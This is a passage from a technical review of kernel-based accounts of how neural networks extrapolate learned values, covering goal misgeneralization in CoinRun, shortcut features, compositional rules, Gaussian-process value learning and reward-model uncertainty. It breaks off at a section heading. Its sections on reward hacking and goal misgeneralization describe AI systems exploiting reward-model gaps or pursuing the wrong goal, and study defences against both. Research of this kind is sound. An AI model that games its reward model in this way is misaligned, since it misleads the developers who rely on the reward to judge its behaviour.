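However, only the average correction spreads through the shared feature. If half the cases raise the output and half lower it by the same amount, the output in an unrelated situation doesn't change. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. The shared feature can make the model more or less inclined to refuse in general, but it can't help the model tell which unfamiliar requests are dangerous. The model can do that only if dangerous requests are more similar to one another than to harmless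 ones.

### Linear growth and constant answers

Some kernels keep growing as the input moves away from the data. A common example is the kernel of a network of ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies its similarity to every training case by the same number, so the correction grows in proportion. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime approach a straight line along any direction from the origin.

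Finite networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern. Straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in their predictions outside the training range. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, even though they could fit these within the range. The same problem would arise for a value with a turning point. If approval rises with a model's deference to its users throughout the training range, this kind of learner keeps raising approval beyond that range, although people might want approval to fall at some point.

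Even a linear target requires varied training data. Xu and colleagues prove that the network learns such a target everywhere if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. Ordinary linear regression needs less variety. For example, a line through the origin fitted to the label 1 at x = 1 predicts −1 at x = −1. For the ReLU network without biases, the similarity between those two points is zero, so training at x = 1 leaves the output at x = −1 unchanged. Xu and colleagues connect this need for varied data to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in the training images, some combinations of features are missing, and the guarantee no longer applies.

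Transformers normally include layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer is enough to stop the growth in infinitely wide fully connected networks. The kernel stays bounded, and so does the average prediction over random initializations. In the paper's experiments with small networks, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalization soon levelled off. Predictions can level off without returning to f₀, so a trained value can persist at a constant strength. The guarantee also depends on how the network learns, because Ziomek and colleagues show that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded predictions, even with layer normalization. Boundedness probably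 matters less for language models than for networks with numerical inputs, because an unfamiliar prompt is usually a new combination of familiar tokens rather than a larger input.

Real networks often drift toward a constant answer when the input is unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compare predictions with the best constant, the single answer that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared error, this is the average label. They tested image and text models, including a transformer, on eight datasets. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how easily a small classifier could tell it apart from the training data. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the predictions came to the best constant. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the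 network.

A fixed kernel with a shared component predicts much the same result, so this is not clear evidence against fallback, even though the starting model has no information about the average label. If f₀ is constant, 100 distinct cases with c = 0.05 move an unrelated prediction 84% of the way from f₀ to the average label. For a pretrained model, f₀ varies across situations, and the formula gives f₀(x) plus most of the average correction. The experiments don't test this prediction for pretrained models because they measured distance from the best constant, not from the starting model.

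Kang and colleagues explain this differently. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker activations in the later layers, so the output depends largely on the bias terms, which come close to the best constant prediction. In their theoretical analysis, the activations weaken because of structure that the weights acquire during training, and a fixed kernel leaves out this structure.

Whatever its cause, the drift gives developers some control over what a model does on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues set up an image task with a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is −3.5, so a network that predicts rewards drifts toward abstaining. In the experiment, it abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right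 answer in its training data. A value learner could have a similar cautious default if asking its operators, on average, scored better than acting in its training cases.

### Which goal the coin agent learns

If the coin always lies at the end of the level during training, the training data fit the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end equally well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the original experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went competently to the right-hand end. Success rates can hide this, because an agent often picks up the coin by accident on its way to the end. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that the standard agent got the moved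 coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

A small kernel model shows how similarity can settle the matter. Describe each place in a level by two numbers, u and v, where u is 1 if the coin is there and v is 1 if the place is the right-hand end. Let the kernel be

k(x, x′) = uu′ + 4vv′

so that being at the end counts four times as much as having the coin. In training, the place with both features has value 1. Its similarity is 5 to itself, 1 to a coin somewhere else and 4 to an end without a coin. Ridgeless regression therefore gives the coin alone a value of 1/5 = 0.2 and the end alone a value of 4/5 = 0.8. An agent that heads for the highest value goes to the end. The learner has not adopted one goal and rejected the other. It has divided the credit according to the kernel, and the agent's choice of the highest value makes the result look all-or-nothing.

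*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* describes another way to compare the goals, which is to write down the labels each goal implies for the test cases and compute how probable those labels are under the kernel's prior. In this small model, the labels for seeking the end are about 1.45 times as probable as those for seeking the coin. The method is hard to use reliably. When one of the post's writers applied it to a three-layer network trained on five points, the prior favoured values that the trained network did not produce. The writer suspected a mistake in the theory or the code.

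Now suppose the coin lies away from the end in 2 of 100 training levels. These levels show that the coin alone has value 1 and the end alone has value 0, so a learner that fits all the data must attribute all the value to the coin. The two eigenvalues in this example are about 497 and 3.2, so the learner takes about 156 times as long to learn which feature is responsible as it does to learn that the place with both features is valuable. If training stops before it has learned this, the agent still heads for the end.

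The experiments broadly agree with this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicates the original result, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region. These agents were trained by reinforcement learning, and their kernels may well have changed, so the match with a two-feature regression is only qualitative.

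Similarity can also determine which of two visible features an agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. On a kernel reading, the agent treated objects that shared a colour as more similar than objects that shared a shape.

### Shortcut features

In the coin example, the training data gave no reason to prefer either feature, but a kernel can also lead a network to rely on the less accurate of two features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). They built datasets with two features and controlled availability by making one feature larger in the input. Networks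 with nonlinear units often relied on the larger feature even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks did so more.

The theoretical account uses a quadratic approximation to the kernel of a wide two-layer ReLU network, with tightly clustered data. Each feature has a size a and a distance μ between its class averages and zero, where a larger μ means higher predictivity. The network relies more on the feature with the larger aμ. A feature that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28. By this rule, the network relies more on the less accurate feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as large as the other.

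Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no such bias, but only by a measure of how the direction of the learned function changes when one feature is rescaled. In their analysis, the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so the direction can't change and the measure is always zero. That eigenfunction still gives more weight to the larger feature. In their experiments, linear models came close to the best possible classifier because the two features often disagreed, so the models could learn from the data which was more reliable. In the coin example's original training levels, the two features never disagree, so even a linear kernel favours the larger one.

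The bias also appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network to classify birds whose backgrounds often matched the type of bird. As the backgrounds became more predictive, the network made more mistakes on birds with the wrong background than the best possible classifier would have. Reducing the background's area or removing its colour made the network more accurate on these birds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability directly from the kernel on four image datasets, including this one. The shortcut label was more available than the true label on all four datasets, in all five runs.

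Value data are likely to contain such shortcuts. If most answers that people approve are polite, politeness may be a larger feature than honesty in the model's representation, even though it predicts approval less well. In the 2% coin example, a few counterexamples were eventually enough, but the learner was slow to use them. The same would hold for rude, honest answers that people approve and polite, dishonest answers that they reject.

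### New combinations of familiar parts

An unfamiliar situation is often a new combination of familiar parts, such as a known act in a known setting where it has never occurred. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyzes how a fixed kernel generalizes to such cases if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. The kernel learner can fit any training set, but its prediction for a new case is always a sum of values, one for each of the case's parts and combinations of parts that appeared in training. For a new pair of familiar parts, the prediction is therefore just one value for the first part plus one for the second.

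Many moral judgments don't have this form. Suppose people approve of telling a friend the truth (+1), and disapprove both of lying to a friend (−1) and of telling a murderer truthfully where his victim is hiding (−1). The learner must judge lying to the murderer. If the kernel counts the parts two situations share, replacing truth with a lie lowers the score by 2, as it did with the friend, and the prediction is −3. If the kernel instead gives one shared part 0.4 of the value of a full match and no shared parts a value of 0, the prediction is −1.65. Both predictions are strong disapproval, but most people would approve of the lie.

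When an input has more parts, the learner can sometimes succeed by using combinations of only some of them. Lippl and Stachenfeld study a task in which a context determines which of two features matters. The learner has seen each feature in each context, so a sum over pairs of context and feature can express the rule and apply it to new combinations of the two features. A value such as "judge by the outcome in one context and by the promise in another" could generalize this way. Equivalence relations can't, because a learner that can only add up one value for each item has no way to conclude that A matches C after being told that A matches B and B matches C.

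Even when a sum can express the right rule, the kernel may not find it. In one family of tasks, the label is the sum of two numbers, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one number comes from a chosen set of p numbers. On new pairs, the learner predicts the true sum multiplied by

pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S measures how strongly the kernel represents single parts, as opposed to the exact pair. With S = 0.4 the factor is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.86 for p = 3. The missing part of the answer went into memorizing the exact training pairs, just as each situation's private feature kept part of the trained shift in the example with c = 0.05. A larger p means more varied combinations in training, and again more of the rule spreads. It makes no difference whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range of the chosen set.

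Shortcuts cause a more serious failure. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone predicted the label for two thirds of the training data. Learners scored 100% or 0% on the new combinations, depending on the kernel. Those that scored 0% had relied on the context and memorized the remaining cases.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on image versions of these tasks, without holding the kernel fixed. These networks also underestimated sums on new pairs, though less so with larger training sets. On the hardest context task, they scored below chance. The kernel theory therefore describes some failures of ordinary networks quite well, at least on tasks that can be solved with a sum. The experiments did not include language models, and the theory doesn't cover text of varying length.

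### Relations between unseen symbols

A fixed kernel can generalize to cases that don't look like its training data on the surface, so success on abstract relations does not by itself show that a network has learned new features. *When Can Transformers Reason with Abstract Symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using tasks built from templates with placeholders. In the simplest task, a string of two equal symbols has the label +1 and a string of two different symbols has the label −1. The training data might include AA, BB and AB, while the test strings contain only new symbols, such as CC and CD.

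A sufficiently wide one-layer transformer provably learns any such task whose labels are numbers, provided that no string fits two templates and that the data are numerous and varied enough. In the proof, only the final layer learns, while the embedding, attention and feed-forward weights stay at their random starting values. With infinite width, infinitely small steps and a penalty on the weights, training is exactly kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel. The result therefore shows what a fixed kernel can do without feature learning.

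An ordinary fully connected network fails at this task. Its kernel for two strings depends on how many positions have the same symbol in both. Neither CC nor CD matches any training string in any position, so the network cannot distinguish them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such networks fail however much data they have, even when all their layers are trained. An attention layer compares the symbols within a string with one another, so the transformer's kernel contains information about which positions hold equal symbols, whatever those symbols are.

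Made-up numbers show how regression uses this information. Suppose two strings with no symbols in common have similarity 0.5 if both are of the "same" type, 0.35 if both are "different", and 0.4 if there is one of each. The new string CD then has similarity 0.4 to the "same" strings and only 0.35 to those of its own type, so a kernel smoother trained on equal numbers of each type would misclassify it. Ridgeless regression can give the "same" strings a total coefficient of 50 and the "different" strings a total of −60. It then correctly predicts 50 × 0.4 − 60 × 0.35 = −1 for CD and 50 × 0.5 − 60 × 0.4 = +1 for CC. The learner can get a new case right if it has the same pattern of similarities as the training cases of its type, even if it is more similar to cases of the other type. But large coefficients magnify small irregularities in the data, which helps explain why the transformers needed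 many examples of a very simple task.

The bound on the error has two terms, one that shrinks like 1/√n as the number of examples n grows and one that shrinks like 1/√ρ as the diversity of symbols ρ grows. Here ρ is 1 divided by the probability that the most likely symbol appears in an example's placeholders. If two placeholders are filled from 1,000 equally likely names, ρ is 500, but with only 10 names it is 5, and adding examples without adding names doesn't reduce the second term. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that a learner with few names must fail, but it fits the prediction that the diversity of examples matters separately from their number.

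Some values have this relational form. For example, whether someone may take a bicycle depends largely on whether the taker and the owner are the same person, not on their names. With enough different names in the training data, a fixed transformer kernel could generalize that rule to names that weren't in the data. The theorem doesn't cover a new sentence structure, though, because that would be a new template.

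It also covers only tasks in which the answer is a number, such as a degree of approval. Producing an unseen symbol is harder. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that, early in training, an attention layer with a large embedding dimension makes almost no progress toward copying a symbol absent from its training data. Adding one trainable parameter to each attention head removes this obstacle.

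## Learning human value judgments from a given measure of similarity

Kernel regression can also be used to learn values directly, instead of to describe a neural network. A researcher chooses a measure of similarity between actions, collects human judgments of some of the actions, and uses regression to predict people's judgments of the rest. Because this measure, the kernel, stays fixed during learning, the researcher can vary it alone between runs and see how the learned values change.

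### Comparisons and demonstrations

People often find it easier to compare two options than to score one. In 2005 Chu and Ghahramani worked out how to learn from comparisons with a Gaussian process. Each option a has an unobserved utility f(a), and the prior makes similar options likely to have similar utilities. The probability that a person prefers a to b is

Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the noise in each utility. The exact posterior has no closed form, so the method approximates it. After a single comparison in which a beats b, the most probable utility of any other option c is proportional to k(c, a) − k(c, b). The comparison therefore reveals nothing about an option that is equally similar to both. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses this approach to find the language model that a user likes best, including among models the user hasn't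 tried.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. In 2011, Levine and colleagues gave the reward function a Gaussian-process prior and also learned from the demonstrations how much each feature should count toward similarity. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies a simpler Bayesian method to language models, with a Gaussian prior on the weights of the reward features. A wide posterior means many reward functions fit the model's observed behaviour.

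### The cost of errors in similarity

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study what happens when a learner's measure of similarity differs from a human's. They compare a Gaussian-process learner's predictions under its own kernel with the predictions it would make from the same labels under the human's kernel.

In the simplest case, the learner has labels y₀ and y₁ for two actions and must predict the label of a new one. Each action has similarity 1 to itself. The rated actions have similarity p to each other, and the new action has similarity g to both. The prediction is then

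g(y₀ + y₁) / (1 + p)

If the learner's value of g is wrong by ε, the prediction changes by ε(y₀ + y₁)/(1 + p). If its value of p is wrong by ε, the size of the change is εg(y₀ + y₁)/((1 + p)(1 + p + ε)). The error in g therefore changes the prediction (1 + p + ε)/g times as much as the same error in p, and this factor is at least 1 for similarities between 0 and 1. For example, with p = 0.5, g = 0.6 and both labels equal to 1, the prediction is 0.80. Raising g by 0.1 changes it to 0.93, while raising p by 0.1 changes it only to 0.75.

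Wynn and colleagues extend the claim to n rated actions, but the formula they print does not reduce to this one when n = 2. The correct prediction is g/(1 + (n − 1)p) times the sum of the labels. For small errors, g then matters more than p only if

g < p + 1/(n − 1)

With 25 rated actions and p = 0.5, this means g must be below about 0.54. At g = 0.3, an error in g does 1.8 times as much harm as an equal error in p, but at g = 0.6 it does slightly less. So with many rated actions, the result holds mainly for new actions that resemble the rated ones less than the rated ones resemble each other. Generalization is also most in doubt for these actions.

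The derivation measures disagreement with a learner that has the human's kernel, not with the human's actual judgments. If people's sense of similarity is a poor guide to some judgment, a learner gains little by matching that sense of similarity.

### Simulated actions

Wynn and colleagues first tested the idea on 50 simulated actions with morality scores from −3 to 3. At each step, an agent chose one of ten randomly selected actions, received its score plus noise, and updated its estimates. It chose by Thompson sampling, which means it drew one plausible score for each action from its current beliefs and took the action with the highest draw. The researchers computed the correct kernel from the morality scores, so actions with similar scores counted as similar. They corrupted the kernel by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers before computing the similarities.

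Wynn and colleagues ran more than 2,300 simulations with three learners and measured how well each corrupted kernel matched the correct one. They report Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between this match and the agents' performance.

| Learner | Correlation with mean reward | Correlation with number of immoral actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process regression | 0.65 | −0.70 |
| Kernel regression | 0.71 | −0.75 |
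| Support vector regression | 0.75 | −0.80 |

Agents with better kernels also needed fewer steps to learn the scores. Agents whose kernels fell below a certain level of accuracy did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity. But the simulations probably overstate the benefit of a good kernel, because the correct kernel already contains the answers.

### Human judgments of fifty actions

The human study used a kernel based on people's similarity ratings rather than on the values themselves. Wynn and colleagues rewrote 50 scenarios about justice from the ETHICS dataset as short actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. They asked 200 people to rate how similar the actions were, and collected more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, with 20 people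 per value.

The agents' kernels came from 20 language models. For 16 models, the researchers computed similarities from embeddings, which are vectors that represent the text. They asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate how related each pair was. None of the kernels matched the human ratings very closely. Correlations ranged from 0.063 for two embedding models to 0.396 for GPT-4.

Each agent spent 1,000 steps learning from feedback on 25 of the actions. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The table gives the correlation between an agent's mean reward and how human-like its kernel was, with the kernel measured on three sets of pairs.

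| Value | Learning phase: all pairs | Held-out phase: all pairs | Held-out phase: pairs of rated actions | Held-out phase: rated–new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
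| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, agents with more human-like kernels earned more reward on the held-out actions. For the same nine, similarity between rated and new actions predicted performance better than similarity among the rated actions, which is consistent with the derivation. Part of this gap could be due to noise, since there are 625 pairs of a rated and a new action but only 300 pairs of rated actions.

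The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all these correlations, including the correlation of 0.13 for social status. A correlation that small could not be that significant with 20 data points, so the test must have counted each language model's 100 runs separately, even though those runs share only 20 kernels. A further experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. When the researchers gradually moved each model's similarities toward the human ones, every model's performance improved.

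The results on safety during learning are also mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, agents with more human-like kernels took slightly more bad actions (those rated below 50) in the learning phase. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer with very low ratings.

Difficulty, meaning how challenging an action would be, is the exception. Wynn and colleagues report no significant effect on held-out actions and suggest that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. But in a control experiment, an agent that used the human similarity ratings as its kernel averaged 66.2 on held-out actions, while an agent whose kernel compared only description lengths averaged 42.6. Human similarity ratings therefore contain some information about difficulty, even though the more human-like language models did no better.

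The control was mainly meant to check whether human similarity helps whatever the task. On morality, the human kernel averaged 71.3 on held-out actions and the length kernel 51.6. Wynn and colleagues then made the reward the number of characters in the description. The length kernel scored higher during learning (80.4 against 70.2) but lower on held-out actions (44.3 against 48.3), which they attribute to a few runs with unlucky splits of the actions. The control confirms that the best kernel for learning depends on the task, but it is weaker evidence that the best kernel for generalization does too.

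In another test, nine chat models received a prompt listing past actions and their rewards, then chose the next action themselves. Most averaged fewer than one immoral action, and the correlation between how human-like a model's similarity ratings were and its reward fell to 0.10. The kernel agents had to learn morality from scratch, while these models had already learned a great deal about it. In Gaussian-process terms, they started with a good prior mean, so their performance depended less on similarity.

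The study covers a narrow form of value learning. Its actions are single sentences without context, and each value is one number averaged over English-speaking internet users in the US, which hides disagreements between people. The agents also can't change their representations, whereas a neural network can during training.

### Reward models with frozen features

The reward models used in preference training often have a similar structure. A language model turns a prompt and an answer into a feature vector h, and a final layer computes the score r = w · h. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's.

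Suppose training adjusts only w, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². Setting the gradient of the training loss to zero gives the score of a new answer with features h as

r = (1/λ) Σᵢ qᵢ [k(h, hᵢ⁺) − k(h, hᵢ⁻)], with k(h, h′) = h · h′

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in comparison i, and qᵢ is the probability that the trained model assigns to the wrong verdict. This is regression with a fixed kernel and a logistic loss instead of squared error. A new answer scores highly if it resembles the preferred answers more than the rejected ones, and the comparisons with the highest qᵢ count the most.

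Freezing the features can work well when data are scarce. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) compares reward models trained on frozen embeddings with fully trained ones. With few or unreliable labels, the frozen-feature models did as well or better and trained in minutes on an ordinary processor. The fully trained models gained more from additional and better labels.

### Uncertainty about unfamiliar answers

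The same features can indicate how far the rated comparisons determine a new score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, computes this uncertainty as

u = √(hᵀH⁻¹h), with H = λI + Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)ᵀ

This is approximately the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process with the same kernel. Suppose the features are length and honesty, λ is 1, and the two answers in each of 99 comparisons differ by one unit of length but are equally honest. The uncertainty about the effect of one unit of length then falls from 1 to 0.1, while the uncertainty about the effect of one unit of honesty stays at 1.

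A language model trained against a reward model can exploit such gaps by finding bad answers that score highly, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called AdvPO, which trains the language model against the most pessimistic final-layer weights of the reward model that are still plausible given the rated data. They prove that a similar formula bounds the reward model's error, up to a constant, if the network is infinitely wide and its NTK matrix is positive definite.

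Their matrix adds up the features of individual answers instead of the differences within pairs, which can hide gaps in the data. If both answers in every rated pair are polite, the comparisons provide no information about how much politeness matters. But the matrix still counts politeness as well covered, so the estimated uncertainty about it is low.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retested AdvPO on summarization and general instruction following. They trained all layers of the reward models, so the features were frozen only afterwards. The table shows how often a stronger model, used in place of human judges, preferred the resulting answers to human-written ones.

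| Task and model | No uncertainty penalty | AdvPO | Ensemble of three reward models | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 47.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9% | 58.1% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 69.1% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9% | 90.0% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
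| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3% | 48.6% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

AdvPO helped in four settings, made almost no difference in one and hurt in one, though some of these results come from a single run. SignCert-PO, the method that Ono and colleagues propose, did better than AdvPO in all six. It gives less weight to an answer if a small change to the final layer would flip whether the answer scores above average for its prompt. It doesn't use the rated data, so it can't measure how far an answer is from that data. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the comparison gives little reason to think that distance from the rated data is what makes such penalties work.

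*RewardUQ* tests the estimates without training a language model against them. The frozen-feature method had the best balance of confident correct and confident wrong predictions in most settings, but not all. It did much better with features from a model trained on human preferences than with those from a general language model. This agrees with Wynn and colleagues' finding that the source of the similarity measure matters. For the two reward models that *RewardUQ* examines most closely, predicted preference probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01, but this error measure doesn't penalize overly wide bounds.

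Other work measures unfamiliarity without a kernel posterior. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted its prediction error from the reward. When they sampled 512 answers to each school mathematics problem and picked the one with the highest score, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. A version that used the features of a random network helped much less, so the choice of features matters here too. On harder reasoning problems outside the small network's training data, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, while ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer raised it to 22.1%.

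Uncertainty can be high even close to the training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), more conservative training produced answers closer to the average of the reward model's training data, yet a group of reward models disagreed more about them. A kernel posterior built from comparisons could show the same pattern, because an answer may be close to the average of the data but differ from its alternatives in a feature that no rated comparison isolated.

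A developer can also use uncertainty estimates to choose which questions to ask people, which is close to the safeguard Soares proposed. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used them to choose 1,400 comparisons for training a reward model. Its test accuracy, averaged over three runs, was 14% better than with the standard method. The answers came from another reward model instead of people.

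## Feature learning: where the fixed-kernel account breaks down

A learner with a fixed kernel, such as a reward model with frozen features, can only reweight the features it already has. Ordinary neural networks can also change their features to fit the labels. On some tasks this greatly reduces the number of examples they need, and it changes which new cases they treat as similar to old ones.

### Sparse parity

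The example about lying to a murderer is a small case of a rule that fixed kernels learn poorly. If we code truth as +1 and a lie as −1, and a friend as +1 and a murderer as −1, then the verdict most people would give (+1 for right, −1 for wrong) is the product of the two numbers. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) studies the general version, called sparse parity, in which the label is the product of k numbers out of n, each +1 or −1, and the learner doesn't know which k.

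Suppose each situation has 40 yes-or-no details, coded as +1 or −1, and the verdict is the product of three of them. There are 9,880 ways to choose the three, and if every combination of details is equally likely, the resulting rules are uncorrelated with one another. A kernel learner that starts from zero and has N examples predicts with a weighted sum of N functions, k(x, x₁) to k(x, x_N), and the labels affect only the weights. Averaged over the 9,880 rules, such a sum can explain at most N/9,880 of the variation in verdicts. With 1,000 examples, that is about 10% for any kernel chosen in advance.

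| Details that matter (out of 40) | Candidate rules | Examples a fixed kernel needs to explain 90% | Examples that identify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 780 | at least 702 | 20 |
| 3 | 9,880 | at least 8,892 | 24 |
| 6 | 3,838,380 | at least 3,454,542 | 32 |

The last column gives the number of error-free examples needed to reduce the chance that another candidate fits them all to below 0.1%. About two dozen judgments therefore contain enough information to identify the rule, but a fixed kernel can't use that information efficiently.

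Training a network by gradient descent doesn't automatically reduce the number of examples needed. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) proves that a network can learn the rule from on the order of nᵏ examples when all inputs are equally likely, which is no fewer than the kernel needs. The network can be smaller, however, because its width depends only on k, while a method with fixed features needs a number of features that grows as a power of n, with an exponent that rises with k. Researchers also believe that with even slight label noise, the number of computing steps grows this way for any method.

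The network gains more when the inputs hint at which details matter. Suppose the three relevant details all agree in half the situations, and all details are random in the other half. When the three agree, their product equals each of them, so each has a correlation of 0.5 with the verdict over the whole dataset. The other 37 have a correlation of zero, and with 100 examples chance shifts the measured correlations by only about 0.1. The first gradient step changes a hidden unit's weights roughly in proportion to these correlations, as *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) explains for a similar problem. The network can therefore find the three details early, and then has only their eight combinations left to learn. In the random half, a model with 1,000 features fixed in advance still explains at most a tenth of the rule on average.

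Daniely and Malach (2020) proved a gap between neural networks and kernel methods on data that mix random inputs with revealing ones. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) reviews their result with a loss scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. On this scale, a network of moderate size gets close to zero loss, while every kernel method of moderate dimension and norm has a loss of at least 1/3.

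A trained network's advantage over the NTK depends on the target function. In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) trained a standard two-layer network on sparse parities and got test errors 10,000 to 1,000,000 times smaller than the NTK's. On smooth targets, the NTK did as well or better. They also studied a zigzag function built by applying one simple function L times, with each application doubling the number of peaks. The NTK needs on the order of 4ᴸ examples to learn it, however deep the network behind the kernel, while the best possible method needs a number that grows only as a power of L. But gradient descent fails on this function even at moderate L, so the result does not show that a trained network would beat the kernel here.

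Feature learning doesn't remove the problem of shortcuts. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that transformers had a stronger bias toward simple rules than simpler networks did on noisy parity tasks, which helped them ignore noise. But when a shortcut was available, the transformers often failed to learn the more complex rule at all. A transformer that can predict approval fairly well from politeness might never learn a more complicated rule about honesty.

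### Measured gaps between networks and their kernels

*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) describes a comparison by Fort and colleagues (2020) between networks and linearized copies, which use the network's gradients at one point in training as fixed features. Copies linearized at the start of training did much worse than the networks themselves on standard benchmarks of real images. Copies linearized later came much closer, which suggests that the network had acquired useful features in the meantime.

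The gap seems to grow as tasks get harder. One comparison, cited in the comments on the forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, found a gap of 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on the small photographs of CIFAR and 18% on part of ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Widening the networks closed only part of the gap.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then tested whether the starting kernel could still predict which tasks would be hard for a network to learn. They replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with the sign of one of the kernel's eigenfunctions, and repeated this for eigenfunctions with smaller and smaller eigenvalues. As the eigenvalue fell, both the networks and their linearized copies became less accurate. The networks also took longer to fit the labels, and their weights moved farther. The kernel therefore correctly predicted the tasks' order of difficulty,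 though not the networks' accuracies.

The linear approximation overestimated the networks' performance on some tasks and underestimated it on others. On the eigenfunction tasks, the linearized copies did much better than the networks. On another set of tasks, where a flat boundary separated the two classes, convolutional networks did much better than their linearized copies. On ordinary image categories, some networks had a large advantage over their copies, but mostly when the training set was large. With little data, the networks could fit the labels without moving far from their starting weights, and the linear approximation is more accurate near those weights.

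For value learning, this suggests that a developer might be able to use the starting kernel to predict which of two moral distinctions will be harder for a model to learn, but not how often the trained model will get either one right. None of the tests in this work involved moral distinctions or language models, though.

### How the kernel adapts

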